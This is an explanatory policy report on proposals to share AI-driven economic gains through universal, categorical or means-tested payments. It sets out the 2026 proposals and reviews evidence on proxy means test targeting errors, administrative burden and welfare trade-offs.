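# Sharing the economic gains from AI through targeted or universal payments: errors, administrative burden and political durability

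## What is being proposed for sharing AI gains, and what a targeting error is

In 2026, politicians, officials and AI companies in the United States and South Korea proposed ways to share income from artificial intelligence with the public. Several of the proposals amount to an AI dividend, a regular payment to the public funded by taxes on AI-related business or by public ownership of it.

A government that makes such payments must decide who gets them. A universal payment goes to every resident or citizen, whatever their income. A targeted payment goes only to people who pass a test of need, such as low income. A categorical payment goes to everyone in an easily observed group, such as children or people over 65. Governments have used all three for generations, in child benefits, pensions and poor relief, so the evidence about them long predates AI.

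### How output can rise while wages fall

Everything an economy produces becomes income, either for workers as pay or for the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. Many earlier machines took over part of a job and left people to do the rest, which made each worker more productive and often better paid. AI may work differently if it can do whole jobs. Where AI is a full substitute, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the software costs, so pay falls as AI becomes cheaper to run. Output keeps growing because firms can add computing capacity much faster than a country can add workers. Wages could still rise if people keep some tasks that AI cannot do, since those tasks would then be the scarce part of production.

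In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles output to 200, workers' pay drops to 50, and owners receive 150. The owners could compensate workers for their entire 10-unit loss and still be 100 units ahead, but nothing in the market obliges them to. The loss would matter less if most workers also owned a lot of capital, but in the United States the top 10% own 93% of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

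How far this will go is uncertain. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, cites economists' forecasts in its Economic Policy Framework that range from modest growth to a doubling of output with a collapse in wages. The present-day effect it cites is much smaller. Employment has grown more slowly in recent years for entry-level American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This finding is about hiring and falls well short of showing that income has moved from labour to capital.

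Anthropic also notes that effective tax rates on labour are well above those on capital, so a shift towards capital leaves the state with a smaller share of a larger economy just as more people need support. If the state takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income in the example above, its revenue rises from 24 units to 37.5, but its share of output falls from 24% to less than 19%.

### Who puts up the money, and who receives it

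Every plan for sharing these gains involves deciding how to raise the money or own the assets, and whom to pay. The first decision does not determine the second. Norway and Alaska both built public investment funds on oil revenue, but Norway spends its returns through the state budget, while Alaska sends residents a yearly payment. A tax on AI companies could likewise finance a cheque for everyone or a benefit for the poor alone. Targeting errors and paperwork come from the choice of recipients. Ownership may still affect whether a programme survives, since some advocates argue that a public stake is harder to revoke than a tax-funded payment.

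People often treat the two decisions as one. Anthropic lists possible revenue sources separately from ways of redistributing the money, but its second list includes both universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Basic income is a rule about who receives money, while a sovereign wealth fund is a form of ownership that leaves open where its returns go.

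Of the 2026 proposals, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June, is the clearest about who would be paid. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, with the shares going into a public fund. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The senator's office estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 "to everyone in America". It mentions no income test and does not say whether "everyone" includes residents who are not citizens. The money might not all be paid out in cash, because the office expects the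 fund to also help guarantee health care, education and housing if the companies keep growing.

OpenAI has suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Gardels). This rule is universal among citizens but would exclude foreign residents. The word "could" also allows for a fund that pays no cash. OpenAI asks policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to seed the fund, so it has not said what it would contribute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere proposed an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the whole set of ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

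In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, governments will need to provide long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force". He suggests mechanisms such as universal basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains, the profit from selling assets. A universal basic income would go to more people than that fraction, including children and pensioners, who are outside the labour force. Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments instead of a regular income.

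Anthropic published its framework alongside that essay, and its proposed recipients change with the severity of job losses. With unemployment near 5%, it favours capital accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, beginning with groups such as young people entering work and employees in exposed occupations. Near 10%, it would add monthly payments for displaced workers who have exhausted their unemployment insurance and for new entrants who have searched for a job without success. For unemployment above any historical peak, it lists basic income and public funds as options but endorses neither. Anthropic acknowledges that "broad-based approaches offer simplicity but may lack precision", while payments tied to displacement are harder to administer. The White House also seems to lean towards assets. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of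 US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance has said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, with a preference for "pre-distribution" over cash.

In South Korea, the AI boom has already boosted tax revenue by raising the profits of the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief policy secretary, proposed on Facebook that part of this excess revenue should go back to the public as a "national dividend". He argued that the gains rest on an industrial base that all citizens built over half a century, according to The Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). This reasoning does not depend on AI replacing workers, because chip profits go to shareholders, key engineers and owners of assets around Seoul either way.

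Kim Yong-beom was much less definite about recipients. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) reported that he left open whether the money should fund start-up capital for the young, a basic income for rural and fishing communities, support for artists, larger pensions or education accounts. Most of these would go to particular groups, which fits poorly with a principle about all citizens.

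The argument that followed was mostly about where the money would come from. An opposition lawmaker, Park Su-young, called the plan a socialist handout of corporate profits and asked what companies would have left to invest. Kim Yong-beom then said he meant revenue from existing taxes, not a new windfall tax, and the presidential office called the post his personal opinion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*.

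In August the government planned to invest the semiconductor tax windfall. *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026) reported that a fund of at least 100 trillion won would support young people, new industries, regional development and education if the National Assembly approved it. In early December Kim Min-seok, chairman of the ruling Democratic Party, returned to the idea of cash with a "K-Bonus" for households. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) reported that the party's policy chief said a supplementary budget could be used for it. The bonus might be paid only once, in which case it would not be a dividend in the sense of a regular payment.

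The last of the proposals needs no legislation. On 18 October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would begin with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund might address. Any cash would therefore probably be targeted or categorical, but Anthropic has not yet specified the populations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), three days after the announcement the company had still not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support.

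### Measuring errors with 100 households

A payment that goes only to some people requires a way to decide who gets it. A means test uses measured income or wealth. Where many people work informally and no agency has reliable income records, governments often use a proxy means test, which predicts income or consumption from visible traits such as housing and assets. Either test can exclude people the payment is meant for or include people it is not meant for.

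Imagine 100 households, of which 20 are poor. The government wants to pay the poor ones, and its test produces this result:

| | Receive the payment | Receive nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor households | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Other households | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All households | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 households are poor, and a payment meant for them reaches 12 of them and 8 households that are not poor. Exclusion error is the share of the intended group that receives nothing, which here is 8 of the 20 poor households, or 40%. Inclusion error is the share of recipients outside the intended group, which is 8 of the 20 recipients, also 40%. Coverage is the share of the whole population that receives the payment, which is 20%.

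The two errors are equal here because the programme pays exactly as many households as there are poor ones, so each poor household it misses is replaced by one that is not poor. If the government loosened the test and paid 30 households, 15 of them poor, exclusion error would fall to 25% and inclusion error would rise to 50%. Paying everyone would reduce exclusion error to zero and raise inclusion error to 80%.

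The false-positive rate makes the error from the same eight non-poor recipients look smaller. It is the share of people outside the intended group who receive the payment, which here is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Some researchers call this figure "inclusion error". An inclusion error of 10% in one study and 40% in another may therefore describe equally accurate tests, so readers have to check whether the denominator is the recipients or everyone outside the intended group.

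Random selection provides a benchmark for these error rates. If the government chose 20 households at random, it would on average pay four poor households and 16 others, so the exclusion and inclusion errors would each be 80%. The test in the table does far better than chance but still misses two in five poor households.

Those eight households may have gone without for different reasons. Suppose the test wrongly rejected five of them, and the other three would have passed but never applied. Take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, measures only the second problem. Under the programme's rules, 23 households qualify (15 poor and eight not poor) and 20 of them collect, so take-up is 87% even though 40% of poor households receive nothing.

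Administrative burden is the time, effort and distress involved in learning about, claiming and keeping a benefit. It helps to explain why people do not apply. Administrative cost, by contrast, is what the state spends to decide eligibility and deliver payments.

These error rates depend on whom the programme is for. Paying a software developer who lost a well-paid job to AI and lives on savings is an inclusion error in a programme for the poor, but correct in a programme for displaced workers. A cleaner who has been poor for years but is still employed falls outside the intended group of the programme for displaced workers. Nobody can calculate an error rate for the plans of Amodei, the South Korean government or Anthropic's fund until they name an intended group.

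The case for targeting is that it gives more money to each poor household it reaches. On a budget of $2,000 a month, a universal payment gives each of the 100 households $20, while a payment targeted with the test in the table gives each of its 20 recipients $100. Even with its errors, the targeted payment delivers $1,200 to poor households, compared with $400 from the universal payment.

Supporters of universal payments point first to the eight poor households that get nothing under the test. A payment to everyone would give each of them $20 without requiring proof of poverty. The state would need only a list of residents and a way to reach them.

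## How a proxy means test picks recipients, and whom it misses

To pay only the poor, a government has to know roughly how much each household lives on, but many governments have no record of this. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, cite an estimate that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to owe income tax, so the tax office has almost no information about them. Officials could ask people what they earn but could not check most of the answers. Countries including Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have therefore used proxy means tests.

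### From a sample survey to a list of recipients

A proxy means test begins with a sample survey that a statistics office has carried out for research. No benefit depends on the answers, so households have little reason to lie. Interviewers record each household's consumption, which is often easier to measure than income, along with traits such as household size, the schooling of the household head, the floor material and whether there is a refrigerator.

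Analysts then run a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how strongly each trait goes with consumption. The usual form is:

log yᵢ = α + β₁x₁ᵢ + β₂x₂ᵢ + … + βₖxₖᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is consumption per person in household i, the x's are the household's traits, and εᵢ is the part of its consumption that the traits do not explain. The standard method, ordinary least squares, chooses the constant α and the weights β that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Because the equation uses logarithms, each trait raises or lowers predicted consumption by a percentage, not a fixed amount.

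Next, interviewers go door to door collecting data on the same traits, but not on consumption. Some countries try to visit every household, while in Georgia households apply first and an interviewer then visits them. The government multiplies each trait by its weight and adds up the results to get the household's score, which is its predicted log consumption. It then pays the households that score below a cut-off.

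Suppose a regression on monthly consumption in dollars produces a constant of 4.60. The weights are −0.10 for each member of the household, −0.25 for an earth floor, +0.20 if the head finished secondary school and +0.35 for a refrigerator. A family of five has an earth floor, a refrigerator and a head who left school early. Its score is:

4.60 − (5 × 0.10) − 0.25 + 0.35 = 4.20

A score of 4.20 corresponds to $67 per person, so the family gets nothing if the cut-off is $60. Its members actually live on $45 each because the main earner has lost work, and they can no longer afford the electricity to run the refrigerator. If they had sold it before the interview, their score would have been 3.85, or $47 per person, and they would have qualified.

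Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017), in *Exclusion by design*, were told in Zambia that some people had taken broken refrigerators and televisions from rubbish tips as ornaments, and that the proxy means test had counted these against them. The researchers also met a couple in their eighties who had almost no income and were caring for a disabled son. The test had rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the brick house they had built when they were working.

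Governments can set the cut-off at a poverty line, so that a household qualifies if its predicted consumption is below, say, $60. They can instead use a quota, ranking households by score and paying the lowest 20%, whatever their predicted consumption. The same formula can produce very different error rates under the two approaches.

### Why the poorest score too high

Visible traits account for only about half of the differences in consumption between households. In *A Poor Means Test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016) built tests of the usual kind for nine African countries, which explained an average of 53% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.53). They point out that a formula typically treats a new refrigerator and a failing 30-year-old one as the same asset. It also cannot include a separate weight for each village, because the sample survey covers only some villages.

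With an R-squared this low, least squares pulls predictions towards the middle. On average, a household's predicted log consumption is only R-squared times as far from the mean as its actual log consumption. If the mean corresponds to $100 per person and R-squared is 0.5, households that actually consume $40 will have an average prediction of about $63, and those that consume $250 will average about $158. With a poverty line of $50, the typical $40 household is poor but scores well above the line.

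Brown and colleagues found that among the poorest fifth of people, predicted consumption was 50% to 100% higher than actual consumption, depending on the country. They set the poverty line so that 20% of each country's population fell below it, but the formula placed only 8% there on average. In the sample from Mali, the only household it classified as poor was not actually poor.

### Error rates in simulations

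The nine-country study simulates selection by applying the formula to surveys that already recorded consumption, then compares the households the formula would have selected with those that were actually poor. As in the example of 100 households above, exclusion error is the share of poor households that the formula misses, and inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not poor. The study uses two poverty lines, one that counts the poorest 20% of people as poor and one that counts the poorest 40%. Under a quota the two errors are equal, so the table gives one figure for each quota.

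| Country | R-squared | Exclusion error, 20% poverty line | Inclusion error, 20% poverty line | Both errors, 20% quota | Both errors, 40% quota |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Burkina Faso | 0.64 | 75% | 40% | 52% | 33% |
| Ethiopia | 0.32 | 95% | 52% | 62% | 41% |
| Ghana | 0.56 | 63% | 35% | 43% | 29% |
| Malawi | 0.57 | 88% | 43% | 55% | 37% |
| Mali | 0.42 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Niger | 0.63 | 88% | 54% | 58% | 36% |
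| Nigeria | 0.58 | 55% | 33% | 39% | 24% |
| Tanzania | 0.59 | 82% | 40% | 51% | 31% |
| Uganda | 0.50 | 66% | 36% | 46% | 34% |
| Average | 0.53 | 81% | 48% | 51% | 32% |

The average errors are weighted by country population. With a cut-off at the lower poverty line, the tests missed four in five poor people, largely because they selected so few people. A quota fixes the number selected, but the average test still missed about half of the poorest fifth, compared with 80% for random selection. At the 40% quota, the tests missed 32%, compared with 60% for random selection. The tests therefore identify poor people better than chance, but not nearly well enough for a programme aimed at the very poorest.

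Brown and colleagues tried to improve on least squares with quantile regression, which predicts, for each combination of traits, the level of consumption that only the poorest 20% of such households fall below. This lowers everyone's score. With the 20% poverty line as the cut-off, exclusion error fell from 81% to 19%, while inclusion error rose from 48% to 62%. These figures imply paying roughly 40% of the population instead of 8%. When only 20% of the population could be paid, the average error stayed at 51%, so the new method reached more of the poor by paying many more people and was no better at ranking households.

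Adding more variables helped only a little. The researchers nearly doubled the number, including details such as water source and whether the house had electricity, but the formula still missed well over half of the poorest fifth with the poverty line as the cut-off. Phone records and satellite images are newer sources of predictors.

Some of the apparent error comes from the surveys used to check the tests. A family that forgets some of its purchases, or has an unusual month, may look poorer or richer than it is. To reduce this problem, Brown and colleagues averaged each household's consumption across surveys in the five countries with repeated interviews of the same households. Most error measures improved, but with a 20% quota the average error was still 48%.

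Simulations can also overstate a formula's accuracy, because researchers often test it on the same households they used to build it. Hanna and Olken avoided this by estimating the weights on half of their households and testing them on the other half. Their surveys covered 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. The Indonesian formula used 82 predictors and the Peruvian one 72, with R-squared values between 0.53 and 0.66. The intended recipients were about the poorest third of households in Indonesia and the poorest 28% in Peru.

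To reach 80% of that group, the government would also have to pay 22 to 31% of the households outside it. Hanna and Olken call this false-positive rate an inclusion error, but it is not comparable with the inclusion errors in the table. If 30 of every 100 households are poor, reaching 80% of them means paying 24 poor households and between 15 and 22 others, so around 40 to 48% of recipients would be outside the intended group.

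The same simulation shows why selection can seem arbitrary to the people involved. Hanna and Olken compared each household with others within five percentiles of it in the income ranking. For cut-offs in the middle of the range, households this close in the ranking received different decisions about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. Brown and colleagues cite fieldworkers in Nicaragua who heard people attribute their selection to a lottery or divine intervention.

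### Bad data, old data and changing fortunes

A formula's error rate assumes that interviewers collect the traits correctly, but they often do not. Kidd and colleagues cite a check of Indonesia's 2011 targeting survey in which 14.7% of entries were wrong, rising to more than 37% in one area. In Cambodia, independent interviewers who revisited households found that local interviewers had made over 90% of those households look poorer than they were, possibly to bring more money into their villages. Interviewers can also miss households entirely. In Lusaka, Zambia, they took so long to find addresses that they ran out of time to visit many homes.

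Even an accurate list soon goes out of date. In Uganda, Kidd and colleagues took the households that a proxy means test would have correctly placed in the poorest 20% in 2011 and rechecked them in 2013. Only 55% would still have been correctly selected. About 38% had risen out of the poorest fifth, and 21% now had scores above the cut-off. Other households had become poor in the meantime, but they would have had to wait for the next survey, which may be years away. Kidd and Athias note that Pakistan took a decade to begin updating its register.

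The formula also becomes less accurate over time. Brown and colleagues built tests from one survey and applied them to the same countries one or two years later. In the five countries where they could do this, the average inclusion error at the 20% poverty line was 55%, compared with 48% in the original nine. Exclusion errors rose by less. Delays in practice are probably longer. For one widely used poverty scorecard, the average gap between survey and release was 3.9 years.

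Frequent updating would not fully solve the problem, because many of the traits change slowly. Someone who loses a job still has the same house, education and television, and so may have almost the same score. A proxy means test is better at finding people who have long been poor than people who have just lost their income. If AI causes sudden job losses, it could miss many of the people affected until they had sold their possessions.

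### Audits of running programmes

Evidence from actual programmes reflects all of these problems. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) is an audit of 42 schemes and registers of the poor in 25 low- and middle-income countries. Kidd and Athias both work at Development Pathways, a consultancy that argues for universal schemes. They used national household surveys to identify recipients, subtracted the benefit from each recipient household's income or consumption, and ranked households by the result.

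They defined the intended group by the size of each programme. If a benefit for families with children reached 7% of such families, they assumed it was meant for the poorest 7%. By this standard, 23 of the 29 programmes that covered a quarter or less of their category missed more than half of their intended recipients. The most accurate, Brazil's Bolsa Família, missed 44%. It used a simple means test in which people declared their own income, and gave each municipality a quota based on local poverty.

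The results varied widely among programmes with a proxy means test. In the table, coverage is the share of the relevant category, such as families with children, that each programme paid. The last column gives the exclusion error that random selection would produce at the same coverage.

| Programme | Coverage | Exclusion error | Exclusion error if chosen at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Juntos, Peru | 16% | 46% | 84% |
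| Pantawid, Philippines | 23% | 48% | 77% |
| Prospera, Mexico | 18% | 54% | 82% |
| Hunger Safety Net, Kenya | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Benazir Income Support, Pakistan | 8% | 73% | 92% |
| Program Keluarga Harapan, Indonesia | 7% | 82% | 93% |
| Mi Bono Seguro, Guatemala | 7% | 96% | 93% |

Guatemala's programme picked recipients slightly less accurately than a lottery would have. Kenya's, which combined a proxy means test with selection by communities, was only a little more accurate than a lottery. The programmes in Peru and the Philippines were far more accurate than chance.

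The audits found much higher exclusion errors than the simulations, but much of the gap disappears when programmes of similar size are compared. Eleven of the audited programmes used a proxy means test and covered 15% to 25% of their category. Their exclusion errors ranged from 46% to 70%, with a median of 54%. Brown and colleagues' simulated errors at a 20% quota ranged from 39% to 62%, with an average of 51%. The comparison is rough because the countries differ and many of the programmes rank only families with children or older people. It suggests that the formula itself accounts for most of the error in a typical programme of that size, and that bad data and poor administration explain the worst cases. The errors above 80% come from programmes that tried to select less than a tenth of their category.

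In *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022), the World Bank, which has promoted proxy means tests, objects to a common way of judging small programmes. If a programme has money for only the poorest 10% but researchers measure it against the poorest 20%, it will appear to miss many poor people even if it selects perfectly. Programmes often have far too little money to cover the poor. The book cites figures for Ethiopia, where 34% of people were poor by the international standard but social assistance covered only 8% of the population, so most of the poor would have gone without under any method of selection.

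This objection does not affect Kidd and Athias's main figures, which compare the recipients of a programme that pays 7% of households with the poorest 7%. It does apply to a second measure in their audits, the share of the poorest fifth that each scheme leaves out, and they acknowledge that low coverage explains part of that result. The Indonesian programme in the table left out 85% of the poorest fifth of its category. With 7% coverage, even a perfect test would have left out 65%, so only the remaining 20 points reflect mistakes in selection. A better test could correct those mistakes, but reaching the other 65% would require a bigger budget.

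The World Bank also criticises all of these error rates, including those from simulations, for counting every mistake equally. With a cut-off at the 20th percentile, paying someone at the 21st instead of someone at the 19th counts as much as paying someone at the 60th instead of someone at the 5th, although the first mistake does little harm. Mistakes near the cut-off are also more common. In Rwanda, Kidd and colleagues found that 75% of the households a test placed in the poorest 20% were in the poorest 40%. They add that 63% of the poorest 40% would get nothing, but a programme that pays 20% of households must leave out at least half of that group.

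Household surveys may also fail to pick up recipients of small programmes, because samples contain few of them and questionnaires may not ask the right questions. The World Bank describes this as a general limitation, and it is a reason for caution about the most extreme audit results, such as Guatemala's. It matters less for large schemes. The universal ones that Kidd and Athias examined missed between 1% (Georgia's old-age pension) and 8% (two Bolivian programmes) of their intended recipients.

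### Gaming the questions

A family has a reason to hide its refrigerator if owning one can disqualify it from the benefit. Hanna and Olken cite research by Camacho and Conover (2011) on Colombia, where the formula gradually became known. Over time, an unusually large number of households had scores just below the cut-off. Real circumstances would not cluster at that exact point, so the bunching suggests that someone was adjusting the answers. Families can do this, and so can local officials who know how the scoring works.

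Governments respond by keeping the weights secret and changing them every few years. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes mistakes and corruption harder to detect. When a local official tells villagers that they are not on the list, they cannot check whether the formula or the official rejected them. Appeals may not help. In the Philippines, according to Kidd and colleagues, a rejected household could only ask for another interview, which would probably produce the same score.

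A government can publish who qualifies without publishing the formula. In an Indonesian experiment that Hanna and Olken describe, all village heads received a list of households eligible for subsidised rice, and in some villages the central government also posted cards to those households. Villages with the cards received 26% more subsidised rice than the others, and the amount that went missing fell by 33% to 58%.

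A more harmful form of gaming would be for families to give up useful possessions, or never buy them, in order to qualify. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. In randomly chosen provinces, the Indonesian government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to a targeting census of 25 million households. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, although the difference later faded. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership did not change. The questions seem to have led some people to underreport televisions for a while without changing what they bought. But the experiment covered only two goods, and families might behave differently if they knew that a particular purchase would end a large monthly payment.

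### Selection by village meeting

Neighbours often know things a formula cannot capture, such as who has just lost work or whose television is broken. Some programmes therefore let communities choose the recipients. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that compared the two approaches in 640 Indonesian villages. In one group of villages, the government used a proxy means test. In another, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest, and a fixed number of the poorest received the payment. In a third, residents met to rank the households, and the government then tested those ranked lowest.

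When the researchers judged poverty by consumption, the formula misclassified about 30% of all households, compared with about 33% for the methods that involved a meeting. The 30% includes both poor households that were left out and better-off households that were selected. Kidd and colleagues report that the formula missed 51% of the poorest 30% of households, the group it was meant to reach.

Villagers were nevertheless more satisfied with the meetings and complained less about the results. The researchers found no sign that local elites had steered the money to their relatives. Instead, residents seemed to judge poverty by more than a household's current consumption. If so, some of the meetings' "errors" were disagreements with the researchers about who deserved help.

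Satisfaction matters in practice because a list that people consider unfair can cause serious trouble. When Indonesia used a proxy means test for an earlier nationwide cash transfer, people protested against the selection in around 30% of villages, according to research that Kidd and colleagues cite. Other research they cite linked the programme to a 5.8% rise in crime.

Results from other countries are mixed on whether community meetings are the better choice. *Targeting Social Transfer Programmes*, a working paper on a cash transfer in northern Kenya, found community selection more accurate than two categorical rules, one based on age and the other on the number of dependants in a household. Kidd and Athias found that Vietnam's national register of poor households, which relies on communities and is updated every year, missed 49% of its intended group, about the same share as the best proxy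 means tests miss. Two Rwandan schemes that also used community selection missed 90% and 97%. Devereux, Masset and Sabates-Wheeler compared targeting methods and concluded that accuracy depends mainly on how well a government designs and runs whichever method it chooses.

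## Whether a fixed budget does more good targeted or spread over everyone

Even the better methods of choosing recipients miss about half of the poorest fifth. Targeting can still do more good than a universal payment, because a government with a fixed budget can pay each recipient more when there are fewer of them. Whether the larger payments make up for the missed households depends mostly on how poor those households are and how much money there is to share.

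### How far targeting raises the average payment

Suppose a government wants to help a share p of the population. Its selection method has an exclusion error of e and a false-positive rate of f, so it pays a share 1 − e of the intended group and a share f of everyone else. Coverage is then:

c = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f

If the budget comes to B dollars for each household in the country, a universal payment gives every household B, while a targeted payment gives each recipient B/c. Only a share 1 − e of the intended group receives the targeted payment, so the average across that group, including the households that get nothing, is B(1 − e)/c. Compared with a universal payment, targeting multiplies the intended group's average receipt by:

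(1 − e) / c

In the example of 100 households, p is 0.2, e is 0.4 and f is 0.1. Coverage is (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2, and the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A monthly budget of $2,000 gives each of the 20 recipients $100, compared with $20 per household under a universal payment. Only 12 of the 20 poor households receive the targeted payment, so poor households average $60.

The multiplier is above 1 whenever 1 − e is larger than f, meaning a household in the intended group is more likely to be paid than one outside it. Even very inaccurate programmes can meet this condition. In the audits by Kidd and Athias, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net covered 20% of its category and missed 70% of its intended recipients, yet its multiplier was 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro was less accurate than a lottery and had a multiplier of about 0.6. The highest possible multiplier is 1/p, which is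 5 when a fifth of households are poor and falls towards 1 as more of the population needs help.

The $60 in the example is an average over twelve poor households that receive $100 each and eight that receive nothing. Spreading the budget over everyone would have given each of the twenty $20. Targeting does better on average because the twelve get $80 more each and the eight get $20 less. That comparison stays the same even if the eight are close to starving and the twelve are just below the poverty line.

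### Weighing large payments to some against small payments to all

Economists deal with this problem by using a welfare function, a formula that turns each household's resources into a score and adds up the scores. Hanna and Olken use this one:

W = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Here yᵢ is household i's income per person before the payment, bᵢ is its benefit per person, and ρ controls how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/(yᵢ + bᵢ)^ρ. With ρ = 3, the main value used, a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $50 as to someone living on $100. This is a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function, which means that doubling a person's income always reduces the value of an extra dollar by the same proportion.

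When ρ = 3, each score is −1/(2(y + b)²), a negative number that rises towards zero as income grows. If each of the 20 poor households lives on $100 a month and counts as one person, a universal payment of $20 moves its score 31% of the way to zero, and a targeted payment of $100 moves it 75% of the way. Twenty households at 31% add up to 6.1 and twelve at 75% add up to 9.0, so targeting does more good even though eight poor households get nothing.

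The result changes if the poor households live on only $40 a month. The $20 payment moves each score 56% of the way to zero, and the $100 payment moves it 92%. The totals for the poor are nearly equal, at 11.1 with the universal payment and 11.0 with the targeted one. If the other 80 households live on $300 and their gains count too, targeting still does more good in the first case, but the universal payment does slightly more in this one. When a payment is large relative to what people have, the first few dollars do most of the good, so leaving anyone out loses much of the benefit.

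Hanna and Olken ran this comparison on their surveys from Indonesia and Peru. They fixed the budgets at roughly the size of two real programmes, about $1.83 billion a year for Indonesia's temporary cash transfer, Bantuan Langsung Tunai, and $274 million for Peru's Juntos. They then moved the cut-off for the proxy means test from paying almost nobody to paying everyone, sharing the same budget equally among the recipients each time. Welfare was highest with these results:

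| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intended group, share of households | 33% | 28% |
| Coverage | 19% | 18% |
| Exclusion error | 58% | 52% |
| False-positive rate | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Multiplier, (1 − e)/c | 2.2 | 2.7 |

A programme that misses more than half of its intended group can score best because much of this exclusion results from limiting the number of recipients. At this coverage, even a perfect test would leave out about 42% of the group in Indonesia and 36% in Peru. Raising the cut-off would add households with higher predicted consumption, most of them less poor, and each addition would reduce the payment to those already on the list.

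The budgets were also small. Spread over Indonesia's roughly 240 million people, $1.83 billion is less than $8 each a year. The simulation is therefore closer to the example of households on $100 than to that of households on $40, because even a concentrated payment is too small for its last dollars to be worth much less than its first. More generally, according to the *Measurement and Interpretation* section of the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, some exclusion is acceptable under most welfare functions of this type if the poor people who are included gain enough.

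Hanna and Olken reached similar conclusions with ρ set at 1 and at 5. They also compared their results with the two real programmes, for which researchers had estimated false-positive rates of about 34% (the Indonesian transfer in 2008) and 6.4% (Peru's Juntos). Juntos was close to the optimum. The Indonesian transfer paid far too many people outside the intended group, but by this measure it would still do more good than a basic income. These comparisons use incomes at a single point in time, so they leave out households that become poor after the survey.

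The welfare total also does not depend on which of two equally poor households gets the money, so it does not measure horizontal equity, the principle that people in the same circumstances should receive the same treatment. Hanna and Olken found that similar households often received different decisions at cut-offs with false-positive rates of around 30% to 40%, a range that includes Indonesia's actual transfer. Unequal treatment disappears when a programme pays everyone and is rare when it pays almost nobody. The optimal programmes in the table are small, so they would probably treat fewer similar households differently, but they would still treat some differently. Hanna and Olken consider unequal treatment the main drawback of targeting. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake could reasonably prefer a universal payment with a lower welfare total.

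### Why a basic income came close in nine African countries

Brown and colleagues judged targeting less favorably. For each of their nine countries, they set the budget equal to the total amount by which the poorest 20% of people fell short of the poverty line. A government that knew everyone's consumption could end poverty with exactly that sum. They divided the budget equally among the people selected by each rule and measured how much poverty remained.

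They used three measures. The poverty rate is the share of people below the line. The poverty gap index is the average shortfall as a fraction of the line, with everyone above the line counted as zero. The Watts index is the average logarithm of the line divided by consumption, again with everyone above the line counted as zero. The logarithm gives extra weight to the very poorest. The table shows averages weighted by population.

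| How the budget is shared | Poverty rate | Poverty gap index | Watts index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No payment | 20.0% | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Equally among everyone | 17.1% | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Among children, up to three per household | 17.0% | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Among people aged 65 or over | 18.1% | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| Standard proxy means test | 16.3% | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Test using quantile regression | 15.5% | 0.033 | 0.041 |
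| Standard method with more variables | 15.4% | 0.033 | 0.041 |

The poverty rate was less than one percentage point lower under the standard proxy means test than under the basic income. Brown and colleagues concluded that a basic income or a simple demographic rule does as well or almost as well as a proxy means test. Payments for children performed much like a universal payment, probably because most African households have children.

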